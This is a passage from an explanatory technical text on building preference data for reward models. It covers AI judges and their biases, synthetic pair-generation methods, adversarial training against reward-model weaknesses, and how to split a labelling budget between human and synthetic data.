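The model that writes the rubric may also receive a reference answer. An answer written by an expert can supply knowledge the judge lacks. Half an hour of expert time would then help grade every response to the prompt, instead of producing a single comparison.

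### What developers say they use

NVIDIA has described combining human preferences, collected through the data company Scale AI, with feedback from language models for recent models in its Nemotron family. In 2026, the coding company Cursor used AI feedback differently for its Composer 2.5 model. During training, a judge checked the model's work against a list of common bugs and inserted a hint wherever it found a bug. The model learned to write the corrected version without the hint.

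How much the largest laboratories rely on AI labels is unknown. Lambert says they still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though synthetic data perform about as well in academic studies. One hypothesis is that human data give developers finer control over a product's behavior, but he knows of no study that has tested it. He advises newcomers to try AI feedback first and expects larger projects to add human labels later.

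### How a judge can add information

A judge can't supply facts it never learned, but its labels can improve a policy, even when the judge and the policy start as the same model. Lee and colleagues used a policy's starting version as the judge, and the trained policy outperformed a baseline that had received only supervised fine-tuning.

One explanation is that judging an answer can be easier than writing one. Suppose a policy answers 30% of questions correctly, but picks the correct answer 80% of the time when shown one correct and one incorrect answer. If it samples two independent answers to each question, exactly one will be correct on 42% of questions. Choosing between them raises the share of correct answers from 30% to 43%. Training on these choices moves the policy towards answers it could already recognise as correct. On the 49% of questions where both answers are wrong, there is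 no correct answer to choose.

Written principles add information from people. A single comparison provides at most one bit and doesn't show which difference decided it. In an earlier example, only 1 comparison in 100 tested whether a policy admitted uncertainty when it should. With one sentence in the criteria, people can instruct the judge to prefer such admissions, and the judge can apply that instruction wherever it is relevant. The judge still has to decide how much weight to give this preference relative to completeness or clarity, because the sentence doesn't specify it.

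Taking the majority of repeated model votes reduces random error, as it does with human labellers, but costs much less. If each vote has an independent 70% chance of being right, the majority of nine votes is right 90% of the time, and the nine votes together cost less than nine cents.

### Errors that votes cannot remove

Real judges make consistent errors on some pairs. Suppose a judge's votes are right 80% of the time on most pairs, but only 30% on the fifth of pairs where the worse response sounds more confident. A single vote is right 70% of the time overall. With 32 votes, the majority is right on nearly all the ordinary pairs and wrong on nearly all the misleading ones. Accuracy rises to about 80%, and more votes can't raise it further.

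Dropping close votes doesn't solve the problem either, because on the misleading pairs the wrong response would still reach the 22-vote threshold 64% of the time. The reward model would learn from these labels that people prefer confident mistakes. Repeated votes would also preserve judges' well-known tendency to favour their own style.

In *Lecture 7*, Lambert passes on an informal rule from early debates about RLAIF that human labels have high noise and low bias, while synthetic labels have low noise and high bias. Suppose people are indifferent between a long and a short answer of equal quality, but an AI judge picks the long one 65% of the time. However many labels the judge produces, the resulting estimate of how often people prefer the long answer will be about 15 percentage points too high. With n unbiased human labels, the standard error is 50/√n points, which is already below 15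 when n is 12, so a dozen human labels would give a better estimate than a million AI labels.

A reward model has to learn thousands of such preferences, and developers don't know in advance which ones the judge gets wrong, so cheap labels can still be worth having. The rule also overstates how reliable human labellers are on difficult tasks. People who repeatedly miss the same error in a summary are biased too, and a judge that detects the error would provide the better label.

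### A test on research proposals

*TASTE* measures how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, a task on which experts often disagree. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

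Other researchers agreed with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models did not differ clearly from chance. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The human figure is uncertain too, because it often combines scores from two researchers who each rated only one of the proposals. When Baig and colleagues counted only cases in which another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but there were only 50 such pairs. More reasoning raised Fable 5's accuracy from 48% to 60%. Of the five models tested this way, only Fable 5 improved both at comparing proposals directly and at scoring them one at a time.

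Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different prompts, with 69% accuracy. If its overall 60% comes from the same runs, it was right on only about 4 of the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. Reward models learn from comparisons within a single prompt, so this weakness matters especially for AI feedback. Models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the prompt, despite instructions in the rubric not to focus on this. Removing the prompt raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 points, so better instructions might fix part of the problem.

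A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time or information. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. A more thorough judge might do better, but its labels would cost more.

### Scarce experts and unreliable judges

The human labels in *TASTE* were also poor before discussion and filtering, when researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs. By the earlier formula for agreement, a reward model would need about 17 times as many of these labels as perfect ones, compared with 1.9 times at 77% agreement.

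The improvement took about 90 hours of researchers' time. Four researchers each spent two and a half hours on every group of five prompts, and the 45 prompts produced 92 usable comparisons. At the $90 an hour that Mercor advertises for experts, each comparison would cost about $88 in pay alone. Developers in such a field have the strongest financial reason to use AI labels, although this evidence suggests they should be wary of them.

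Experts can also be scarce in fields with well-established answers, because few people have learned the subject. A judge may do much better there, especially if it can solve the problem itself or consult a reference answer. Lambert's general view is that synthetic data dominate where models are more reliable than people, but that people remain essential at the limits of what models can do and for establishing which answers are correct.

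Feedback from experiments can also make up for weak initial judgement. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed machine-learning experiments, saw the results and decided what to try next on eight open-ended research problems. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model was newer than those in the *TASTE* experiment, and the task was different. But results could expose its mistakes as it worked, whereas a judge that labels proposals gets no such correction.

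The number of available experts is therefore a poor predictor of whether a model judge can replace them. AI labels are most doubtful where experts disagree and no experiment or reference answer can settle who is right, although the direct evidence for this comes from one small benchmark in one field. Collecting more votes from the same judge is unlikely to help there, but an hour of discussion between two experts may improve the labels considerably.

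## Generating pairs in which the better response is known in advance

A judge that compares two existing responses is least reliable when they are close in quality. Developers can avoid this comparison by deciding which response will be better before generating the pair. They might ask a model for one good answer and one bad one, or take a good answer and make it worse. The label then follows from how they made the pair, and it is correct as long as the procedure worked as intended.

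### Opposite instructions

The simplest procedure gives one model two opposite instructions. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, proposed the following steps:

1. Take a prompt, such as a conversation in which a user wants to ruin someone's reputation.
2. Make two copies, one describing the assistant's next reply as harmless and the other describing it as harmful.
3. Let the model write a reply to each copy.
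4. Pair the two replies under the original prompt and label the "harmless" one as better.

The two copies of the prompt should differ in as few words as possible. If the first also asked for detail, the better replies would usually be longer, and the reward model could learn to reward length.

Yang and colleagues tested the resulting reward models on 2,000 human comparisons. The reward model trained on replies written by a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model agreed with people on 52.4% of harmlessness comparisons and 64.4% of helpfulness comparisons. The one trained on ordinary pairs judged by the same LLaMA model agreed on 35.6% and 60.6%. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the difference on helpfulness shrank to half a percentage point.

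The method therefore helps most when a model is better at writing replies as instructed than at judging them. In a further test, the team kept the contrasting replies but had the model relabel them. When the 7-billion-parameter model relabelled them, GPT-4 preferred the policies trained on the original labels in 76% to 89% of comparisons. With the larger model, relabelling led to better story outlines, which won 64% of comparisons. Today's judge models are much stronger than either model, so the method's advantage is probably smaller now.

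The instruction also doesn't guarantee the result. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) notes that a model may misunderstand an instruction and that sampling is random. Suppose the model doesn't follow the "harmful" instruction a fifth of the time and writes two equally good replies. Half of those pairs will be labelled wrongly, which is 10% of all pairs. By the earlier noise formula, 100,000 such pairs are about as useful as 64,000 with perfect labels.

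### One pair from start to finish

*RMBoost* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has a model write one response, then gives it a list of qualities and has it rewrite the response to be better or worse on some of them. The paper's example starts from a Reddit post. The poster's parents broke down and called the motoring club AAA, but a police officer made them use another tow truck, which cost $115. The driver estimated the trip at over 6 miles, while the poster's map showed about 4. The poster asks whether the company cheated them.

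The model first wrote a good summary of 86 words. The developers had already decided to label the second summary "worse", so they asked the model to pick some qualities from a list of coherence, accuracy and coverage, and to write a summary that was worse on those. The second summary had 69 words and left out the call to AAA and the officer's order to move the car, but kept the price, the distance and the demand for cash. The training example contains the post, both summaries and a label marking the first as better.

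Most people would probably agree with that label. But both summaries omit the 4-mile measurement and the poster's question, which are the point of the post, so a reader who wants something brief could reasonably prefer the shorter one. The pair also slightly biases the reward model towards longer responses, and this was a general pattern. On a question-answering dataset, the better responses from both RMBoost and RLCD tended to be longer than the worse ones, although RMBoost's length ratios were closer to those in the original data.

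When Shen and colleagues replaced the list of qualities with a plain request for a good or bad response, the accuracy of one reward model on question answering fell from 68.0% to 63.7%. Skipping a final quality check by a judge lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. The method requires someone to write down every quality that matters, and it uses about 30% more tokens than RLCD.

### A strong model against a weak one

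Developers can also keep the prompt the same and use two different models. ALMoST, a 2023 method, sends the same prompt to a stronger and a weaker model and labels the stronger model's response as better. This assumes that a model that is better on average is also better on each prompt. If the stronger model's response is better 80% of the time, a fifth of the labels are wrong, and developers need 2.8 times as many pairs as they would with correct labels. A wider gap between the models reduces these errors but makes the two responses in each pair easier to tell apart.

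The better response doesn't have to be very good. In an experiment reported in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters generated the better responses and a smaller model generated the worse ones. Training an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on these pairs with DPO worked about as well as training it on the original Tülu 3 preference data, for which much stronger models had generated the better responses. The average benchmark score was 0.4 points higher with the pairs from the small models.

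In another run, the better responses came from a small Llama model that was worse than the Tülu model at school mathematics. Training on these pairs still raised the Tülu model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 5.5 points. DPO can apparently learn from the direction of an improvement even when both responses are worse than the policy's. The open model Olmo 3 used the same approach, which helps explain how it could be trained without on-policy comparisons. However, these experiments trained policies directly. An explicit reward model has to score the policy's own responses, and the two weaker models that generate its training pairs may never produce anything similar.

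### The best and worst of 64

*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024), short for "best and worst of N", keeps the data on-policy. The researchers first train a base model on human comparisons. The policy then generates 64 responses to each new prompt, and the base model selects the best and the worst to form a pair. The researchers can drop pairs on which the base model has low confidence. They train the final reward model on an equal mix of human and generated pairs.

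The method assumes that the base model is more reliable on extreme cases than on close ones. On summaries of Reddit posts, a reward model trained on half of the available human data was 70.9% accurate. Adding pairs chosen from 64 responses raised its accuracy to 72.5%, while adding pairs made from two responses lowered it to 70.2%. The reward model's picks from 64 responses also beat an ordinary response from the starting model 90.4% of the time, up from 85.2%, according to a separate model trained on human comparisons. These gains matched or exceeded those from adding a similar amount of human data.

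Part of the improvement came from a better teacher, the base model, which was already 72.5% accurate. It compared two responses side by side, which is often more accurate than scoring each alone. Training on the generated pairs, which contained no new human judgements, transferred this accuracy to a reward model that can score single responses.

Pace and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If the base model's predicted probability is never off by more than ε, then with enough samples the label is right with a probability of at least:

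1 − 2ε

With ε = 0.1, that is 80%. But the bound has to hold for every pair, and the rare flaws discussed earlier violate it. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a flaw that the base model scores above everything else. For 6.2% of prompts, at least one of 64 responses will have the flaw, and the method will label a flawed response as the better one. Only 0.2% of random pairs would contain the flaw. Pace and colleagues mention this danger and saw no sign of it with up to 64 samples, though their accuracy tests would be unlikely to expose a single rare flaw.

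### How the methods compare

Shen and colleagues tested RMBoost against three other methods. A large Google model, PaLM 2-L, generated the data, and the team trained four small reward models on each of three datasets. With the original training data alone, accuracy averaged 75.7% over the twelve combinations. The table gives the corresponding averages with generated data.

| Source of the generated pairs | Generated pairs only | Generated and original pairs |
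|---|---|---|
| Judge labels two existing responses | 63.7% | 73.0% |
| Best and worst of many (West-of-N) | 66.3% | 75.5% |
| Opposite instructions (RLCD) | 67.9% | 77.2% |
| Deliberate rewriting (RMBoost) | 68.4% | 78.6% |

Choosing the label first worked better than asking a judge afterwards, but no method matched the original data on its own. The test pairs came from the same sources as the original training data, which gave that data an advantage. GPT-4 supplied the original labels for one of the three datasets, so the figures only partly measure agreement with people.

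The ranking is also uncertain. Pace and colleagues found that West-of-N beat RLCD, but Shen and colleagues found the reverse. Each team found its own method best. One possible reason is that Pace and colleagues took their responses from the policy itself and focused mainly on how well the reward model selected among such responses.

### Damaged and checkable answers

Some prompts make the label easy to verify. Lambert's *Preference Data* gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer sends GPT-4.5 the full request, then sends it again without the rule about the letter. The first poem opens with "Golden swimmer, circling slow" and the second with "In circles bright, the goldfish glides". The developer pairs both poems with the full request and labels the first as better.

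Dropping a rule doesn't always produce a violation. If the rule had been to stay under 100 words, the second poem would have followed it by accident, and the label would have been arbitrary. A short program can catch such cases because the rule concerns letters or word counts. But it can't check whether the first poem is good, so the reward model may learn to prefer a bad poem that follows the rule over a good one that breaks it.

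Code can be damaged in a similar way. A developer can take a program that passes its tests, change one operator and run the tests again. If a test fails, the damaged version is clearly worse. If they all pass, the change may be harmless, or the tests may be too weak to detect the fault, so the developer should discard the pair.

On mathematics problems, a policy makes enough mistakes by itself that the developer doesn't need to introduce errors deliberately. The developer samples several solutions, compares each final answer with the known one and pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one. If the policy solves a problem 30% of the time, eight samples will include both kinds 94% of the time. At a 1% success rate, this falls to 8%, so the hardest problems contribute the least data. A solution labelled correct may also contain faulty reasoning, since two errors can cancel and give the right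 answer.

When a program can check every answer, developers may not need a reward model for that task. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade project used programs to score mathematics and code directly, and removed those prompts from the stage that used its reward model. In an early run that left mathematics prompts in, the policy's score on a competition benchmark fell by 2%. Checkable pairs are more useful for a reward model that must handle mixed requests, where a correct calculation is only part of a good answer.

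### When the reward model recognises the author

A reward model can learn the wrong feature even when every label is correct. Suppose model A writes every better response and model B every worse one, and A uses headings in 90% of its responses while B uses them in 30%. When only one response in a pair has headings, it is the better one 95% of the time. The reward model can score well on this data by detecting headings, without learning anything about accuracy. When it later scores responses from a single policy, headings no longer indicate which response is better, and optimising against the reward model adds more of them.

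If a judge learns a shortcut from generated pairs, tests on pairs made the same way won't reveal it, since the shortcut works there too. The judge's written explanations may not reveal it either, because a judge can rely on length or formatting and then invent plausible criteria, as Chen and colleagues warn in *RIGHTDIFF*.

Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, countered the shortcut by taking the bad responses from the stronger model. They used two versions of DeepSeek-V3, with the newer one as the stronger model, and made each pair as follows:

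1. A model rewrites the prompt into a related but different one. A good answer to the new prompt should look like a good answer to the original without being one.
2. A judge checks that the two prompts really ask for different things.
3. The weaker model answers the original prompt.
4. The stronger model answers the rewritten prompt.
5. The developers pair both answers with the original prompt and label the weaker model's answer as better.

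If the original prompt asks how to freeze bread, for example, the rewritten one might ask how to freeze bread dough. The stronger model's answer will be fluent and well organised, but it will answer the wrong question. To rank it as the worse response, the reward model has to use both the prompt and the answer. The team also tried the more direct method of asking strong models for answers with subtle errors, but it didn't work.

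Reversing the roles in every pair would create the opposite shortcut, a preference for the weaker model's style. Style stops being a cue when each model supplies the better response equally often. The NVIDIA team mixed its generated pairs with about 46,000 human comparisons, for a total of 82,000, so the reward model had signals other than style to learn from. The largest reward model trained on this mixture scored 95.2% on RewardBench, a common accuracy test, though this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the generated pairs. The generated pairs mainly train a reward model to penalise answers that miss the question, and give it little practice in spotting a false statement in an answer that is on topic.

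### Pairs that differ in one feature

Developers can train against a shortcut more directly with pairs that differ only in an irrelevant feature. They might have a model reword or lengthen an answer without adding content, then label the two versions a tie. The training loss then counts each version as winning half the time. It is lowest, at 0.69, when both have the same score. If the reward model scores the longer version 2 points higher, the loss rises to 1.13, and training pushes the scores back together.

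This approach requires a list of irrelevant features, and such a list can always be extended. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start from the relevant features instead. In their method, called Crome, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites an answer to improve or damage one of them while changing as little else as possible. Training on pairs of original and rewritten answers teaches the reward model to respond to those qualities.

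Crome's second set of pairs teaches the reward model to ignore irrelevant differences between answers. The developers take two answers, place them under an unrelated question and label them a tie. For example, two answers about freezing bread are equally useless to someone who asked about tax, even if they differ in length or layout. The reward model is trained to give them equal scores, and the developers don't have to name length or layout in advance. In principle, it could learn to ignore style only in off-topic answers, so the method needs testing on on-topic ones.

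The results suggest that the lesson carries over to some extent. Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, with Gemini 2.0 Flash writing the extra pairs. For a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters that compares responses side by side, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 81.2% to 87.8%. An earlier method that adds responses to other prompts reached 82.5%. Crome also did better than that method on 21 of 23 kinds of superficial change, such as paraphrases and added irrelevant text. However, the version that scores each response separately was 3.3 points worse on difficult chat comparisons.

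In best-of-n selection, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice to the ordinary reward model's in 28% of cases with 4 samples and 45% with 32. The ordinary model's share also rose, from 14% to 22%, because ties became less common. Crome was clearly better at both settings, winning about 67% of the cases that weren't ties. However, its relative advantage didn't grow with more samples, and 32 is still too few for a demanding test.

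Paraphrases were less reliable as ties because rewording can accidentally change the content. Another variant rewrites the losing answer to match the winner's substance while keeping its original style. This variant worked best against superficial changes, whereas ties between answers placed under unrelated questions worked best on RewardBench.

In theory, naming the relevant features might be enough. Under idealised assumptions, the number of pairs needed provably depends only on the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features, so going from 100 irrelevant features to 10,000 would roughly double the number of pairs. The proof assumes that each rewrite changes exactly one relevant quality, which real rewrites only approximate. If the list leaves out a quality that people care about, Crome makes no pairs to teach it.

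### Searching for bad responses with high scores

Adversarial training looks for the reward model's mistakes instead of guessing them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use reinforcement learning to train a second policy, the adversary, whose only purpose is to find them. It needs two reward models, the target and a reference, and it earns:

adversary's reward = target score − λ × reference score

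This applies only when the target scores the response above the starting model's average, and λ is around 10. The adversary therefore learns to write text that the target scores highly and the reference scores very low. Bukharin and colleagues keep the most extreme cases and pair each with an ordinary, above-average response, which they label as better. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

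The adversary found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third, with 340 billion parameters, to text without punctuation. Human judges checked about 50 examples for each model and confirmed between 79% and 100% of the attacks.

In tests with real preference data, policies trained with the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with ordinary ones. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so a standard accuracy test would not have shown most of the benefit. In a separate experiment with a simulated annotator, the best policy was only slightly better than before, and the main gain was protection against overoptimisation. Using many more than 1,000 pairs made the policy worse, probably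 because the attacks resembled one another.

The two rounds tripled the computing for the whole process, from 224 to 672 processor hours. At the $4 an hour assumed earlier, the extra computing would cost about $1,800, which would buy roughly 1,400 crowdworker comparisons. Ordinary comparisons would be unlikely to include a response without punctuation, let alone a thousand examples of a known weakness.

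### Flaws that nobody has named or found

These methods suit flaws that a developer can describe and a model can reproduce. One example is the invented citation from earlier, which labellers would rarely see in ordinary comparisons. Once someone adds "the sources exist" to the list of qualities, a model can replace the real sources in answers with invented ones and produce thousands of correctly labelled pairs. A subtle gap in a legal argument is harder to produce because the mistake must be convincing. NVIDIA's failed attempt to order subtle errors suggests that this can be difficult even for strong models.

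Labelling two responses as tied under an unrelated question can weaken a reward model's stylistic preference even if nobody has identified it, but it can't teach the model to check sources. That requires a pair in which one response cites a real source and the other cites one that doesn't exist. Nothing directs a generator to make such a pair unless its instructions or its own list of qualities mention whether sources are real.

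Automated search doesn't require anyone to name a flaw in advance, but it steers away from flaws that both reward models overrate. Suppose both models give a response with an invented citation a score of 3, far above average. With λ at 10, the adversary's reward is 3 − 30, or −27. Its reward is 21 for a response that the target scores at 1 and the reference at −2. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss flaws that both models overrate. Like active learning with an ensemble, the search is therefore least likely to find the most widespread flaws. Finding those takes information that neither reward model has, which could come from a person who looks up the citation or a program that checks it against a library catalogue.

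## Dividing a budget between human and synthetic data

According to the first experiment to compare human and synthetic data at equal cost, a developer with a few hundred dollars should spend most of it on synthetic comparisons. With a larger budget, the best split depends on how the human labels are used. Simply adding them to a synthetic dataset brought no benefit in that experiment, but other projects gained much more by having people correct a judge's likely mistakes or guide its labelling.

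### What the same money buys

Banerjee and colleagues estimated that a crowdworker comparison costs $1.30, and they priced synthetic pairs by counting tokens and applying commercial rates. An 8-billion-parameter Tülu model wrote conversations in the voice of randomly chosen personas and ended each with two candidate replies. Qwen3-32B then judged each pair by voting 32 times, with the replies in random order. A finished pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation.

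Nearly all of this money went on judging. Writing the helpfulness conversations cost $16, while judging them cost $1,053. A single vote matched the eventual majority 92% of the time, so a developer could avoid most of this cost by asking for fewer votes. With one vote in each order, a helpfulness pair would cost less than a tenth of a cent. Each Qwen vote cost between 0.03 and 0.06 cents. Three years earlier, *JudgeLM* (2023) reported spending about $4,000 on 100,000 judgements by GPT-4, or 4 cents each.

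| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs, helpfulness | Synthetic pairs, summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

The team trained three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They fine-tuned each model on the better response from every pair, then ran DPO on the pairs. The human comparisons came mainly from the general-purpose part of HelpSteer3 for helpfulness and from OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries for summarisation. Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's responses with reference answers to 2,048 test prompts per task.

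### Early gains that level off

Most of the benefit from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending on helpfulness and the first $100 on summarisation. Further spending helped little and sometimes made results worse. When the budget reached $1,000, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its replies that ended mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues recommend tracking that share as an easy-to-measure warning sign. They think the gains levelled off because every pair came from one small generator and one judge, so extra pairs added less and less information.

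Models trained on human data from HelpSteer3 stayed close to their starting level with 76 to 769 comparisons, but kept improving as more were added. With $13,000 of human data, Llama and Qwen overtook their best synthetic results, but Olmo did not. On summarisation, models trained on human data never caught up with those trained on synthetic data. Llama reached a 59% win rate with $13,000 of human data and 72% with synthetic data that cost at most $1,000. Small amounts of human data made Qwen worse at summarisation, which it could already do fairly well. Its win rate fell from 41% to 20% after 230 comparisons, and it needed about 6,000 to recover.

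The source of the human data also mattered. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset uses Reddit comment scores as a proxy for people's preferences. Models trained on it fell below their starting level in all three families, even after the team restricted the topics and filtered out close scores.

### Why mixtures did worse

Banerjee and colleagues also divided $13,000 between the two sources, spending 95% to 99% of it on human data. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that the 95% split for helpfulness buys about 9,500 human pairs and 64,000 synthetic ones. The 99% split buys about 9,900 and 12,700. Nearly every mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone. For Llama on summarisation, every mixture scored between 52% and 56%, below both human data alone and synthetic data alone.

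The team suggests that mixing may dilute the better source, but dilution is probably not the whole explanation. The 99% split for summarisation includes about 6,700 synthetic pairs, more than the $100 worth that produced most of the improvement on its own. Adding 9,900 human pairs apparently undid part of that improvement. Response lengths suggest that the two formats conflict. Summaries averaged 213 tokens from models trained on human summaries, 92 from models trained on synthetic ones, and only 37 from models trained on the mixture.

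### How far the result reaches

The experiment compares whole datasets, including the replies as well as the labels. The synthetic replies came from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, so fine-tuning on thousands of them teaches a base model how to answer at all. For $100, a developer gets 9,800 such examples or 76 human-labelled ones. Much of the synthetic data's early lead could therefore come from the replies, and a policy that already follows instructions would probably gain less.

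The format of the helpfulness test also favoured the synthetic data. The test prompts came from Anthropic's dataset, and the generator received a sample conversation from it as a style guide. After filtering, the synthetic conversations averaged 180 tokens, the same as Anthropic's, while HelpSteer3's averaged 1,052. On summarisation, the human comparisons lost even though they came from the same source as the test prompts. However, the evaluator had instructions to reject summaries that repeated themselves or ran longer than the original post, almost regardless of content. Base models tend to ramble, and a few hundred examples may not be enough to correct this.

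Using a language model as the evaluator is another weakness. On the small samples that two team members also judged, it agreed with them 66% to 78% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. If language models share preferences that most people lack, an AI evaluator will overrate policies trained on another model's choices. On the other hand, the small generator probably limited how well the synthetic data performed. With a stronger one, the win rate might level off later or at a higher value.

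The experiment also used DPO throughout, so it doesn't test whether an explicit reward model trained on either dataset would withstand optimisation. The team varied only the share of money spent on each source, without giving human annotators a particular role. Banerjee and colleagues suggest testing small amounts of targeted human data next. There is therefore a fairly strong case for starting with cheap synthetic data, but the experiment is evidence against only unplanned mixtures of the two sources.

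### Sending the judge's likely mistakes to people

One way to target human labels is to have a model judge label every pair and people relabel the ones it probably got wrong. *CoAnnotating* (2023) tried an early version with ChatGPT, dividing the work according to the model's uncertainty. It estimated that, for the simple task of sorting news stories by topic, this division could cut costs by 33% without falling below human accuracy.

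Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, applied the idea to preference data:

1. A language model labels every pair, guided by written principles and a few examples.
2. A reward model trains on those labels and then scores the same pairs.
3. The developers rank the pairs by how strongly the scores support the label.
4. They keep the labels near the top of the ranking and send pairs near the bottom to people. At the very bottom, where the scores firmly contradict the label, they reverse it without asking anyone.
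5. A new reward model trains on the corrected data, and the process repeats.

Suppose the judge usually prefers accurate summaries but picks the inaccurate one in one pair. The reward model has learned the usual pattern, so it might score the chosen summary 2 points below the rejected one. The pair then falls to the bottom of the ranking, where someone can correct it.

Xu and colleagues matched the quality of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human labels on public human comparisons of chat replies and summaries. For 100,000 pairs at $1.30 each, that would cut the cost of human labelling from $130,000 to between $7,800 and $9,100. Policies trained on the corrected data outperformed those trained on the fully human-labelled data.

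This method finds occasional errors much more easily than consistent biases. If the judge always prefers the more confident response, the reward model learns the same preference, and the wrong labels rise to the top of the ranking. Xu and colleagues have people check some pairs from the top, but fewer than 0.1% of the data, which is at most 100 pairs out of 100,000. If a bias had corrupted 3% of the top labels, people would see about three examples, too few to reveal a pattern.

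The judge's error rate gives a rough budget for corrections. If the judge is wrong on 15% of pairs, people would have to relabel 15%, assuming the developer could find every mistake. Real methods miss some mistakes, but a small buffer can make up for most of the loss. *ACT as Human* (2025) tested a similar approach on six annotation datasets and found that adding a 10% buffer to this ideal budget almost closed the remaining performance gap on four of them.

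### Using human labels to guide machine labelling

A human label can also influence many machine labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with 40 million preference pairs from public sources, many with unreliable labels, and cleaned them in two stages.

In the first stage, people verified a small set of pairs under strict rules. They had to use a search engine to check facts and have programs run to check code. They could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves. The verified pairs then served three purposes:

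- They tested the current reward model.
- Each pair that the reward model got wrong became a search query for up to eight similar pairs in the unverified data. Hesitant correct predictions also brought in some, with four for a prediction made at 60% confidence and one at 90%.
- When a group of language models labelled the new pairs, similar human-verified pairs appeared in the prompt as examples.

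After eight rounds, this stage had produced about a million pairs. The second stage used no human labelling. It kept existing labels that matched the reward model's predictions and used the language models to label the rest. Another reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, filtered the data further. About 26 million pairs remained, of which less than 4% were human-verified, since those came from the first stage.

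An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the result averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Quantity alone did not explain the improvement. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million uncleaned pairs did not improve on the initial reward model, while about 290,000 cleaned pairs were enough to beat the previous best.

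Liu and colleagues measured what people contributed in the first round. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human checking raised it by 2.3 points, and including human-verified examples in the judges' prompts added another 0.9 points.

The information and tools available to annotators also made a large difference. The reward model gained 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, 1.1 when they also had notes on what a good answer needed, and 3.2 when they had the full rules, with search and other tools. A developer may therefore do better with fewer, well-checked labels than with many quick ones. The rules allowed AI assistance, so the largest gain reflects people and models working together.

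These comparisons cover only one round and used judge models from 2025. Liu and colleagues could not afford to use the strongest reasoning models of the time at this scale, and better judges might need less human guidance. The annotators also followed written guidelines for each pair instead of expressing their own preferences, so the method may miss minority tastes. Even so, the results are good evidence that human labels can improve a large synthetic dataset when they are used to decide which machine labels to trust.

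### How far a judge can stretch human labels

Statistical methods give a more exact way to divide the budget for the simpler task of measuring how often people prefer one policy to another. A language model judge can compare thousands of responses cheaply, but its average score may be wrong. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026), a study of machine translation, 95% confidence intervals based only on a language model's scores contained the true difference about 30% of the time.

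A small set of human labels can correct the bias. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) set out the general method, which for an average is:

estimate = average judge score on a large set + average of (human − judge) on a small set

Suppose the judge prefers a new policy in 70% of 20,000 comparisons. On another 400 comparisons, people prefer it 58% of the time and the judge prefers it 66% of the time. The judge's rate is therefore 8 points too high, and subtracting this from 70% gives a corrected estimate of 62%. If the 400 comparisons are a random sample, this estimate is right on average, however biased the judge is.

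A noisy judge can still make the estimate less precise than human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = λ × judge average on the large set + average of (human − λ × judge) on the small set

If the large set is big enough for its average to be almost exact, only the n comparisons in the small set contribute uncertainty. Writing H for the human label and J for the judge's score:

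variance = [Var(H) − 2λ Cov(H, J) + λ² Var(J)] / n

This is lowest when λ = Cov(H, J) / Var(J), which gives:

variance = (1 − ρ²) × Var(H) / n

Here ρ is the correlation between the human labels and the judge's scores. Human labels alone have a variance of Var(H)/n, so the judge multiplies the value of each human label by:

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Each label is worth 1.3 labels at a correlation of 0.5, almost 2 at 0.7, and 5.3 at 0.9. In the example, if ρ is 0.7, the best weight is about 0.75 and the estimate becomes 61%. Its margin of error is 3.5 points, compared with 4.8 for the 400 human labels alone.

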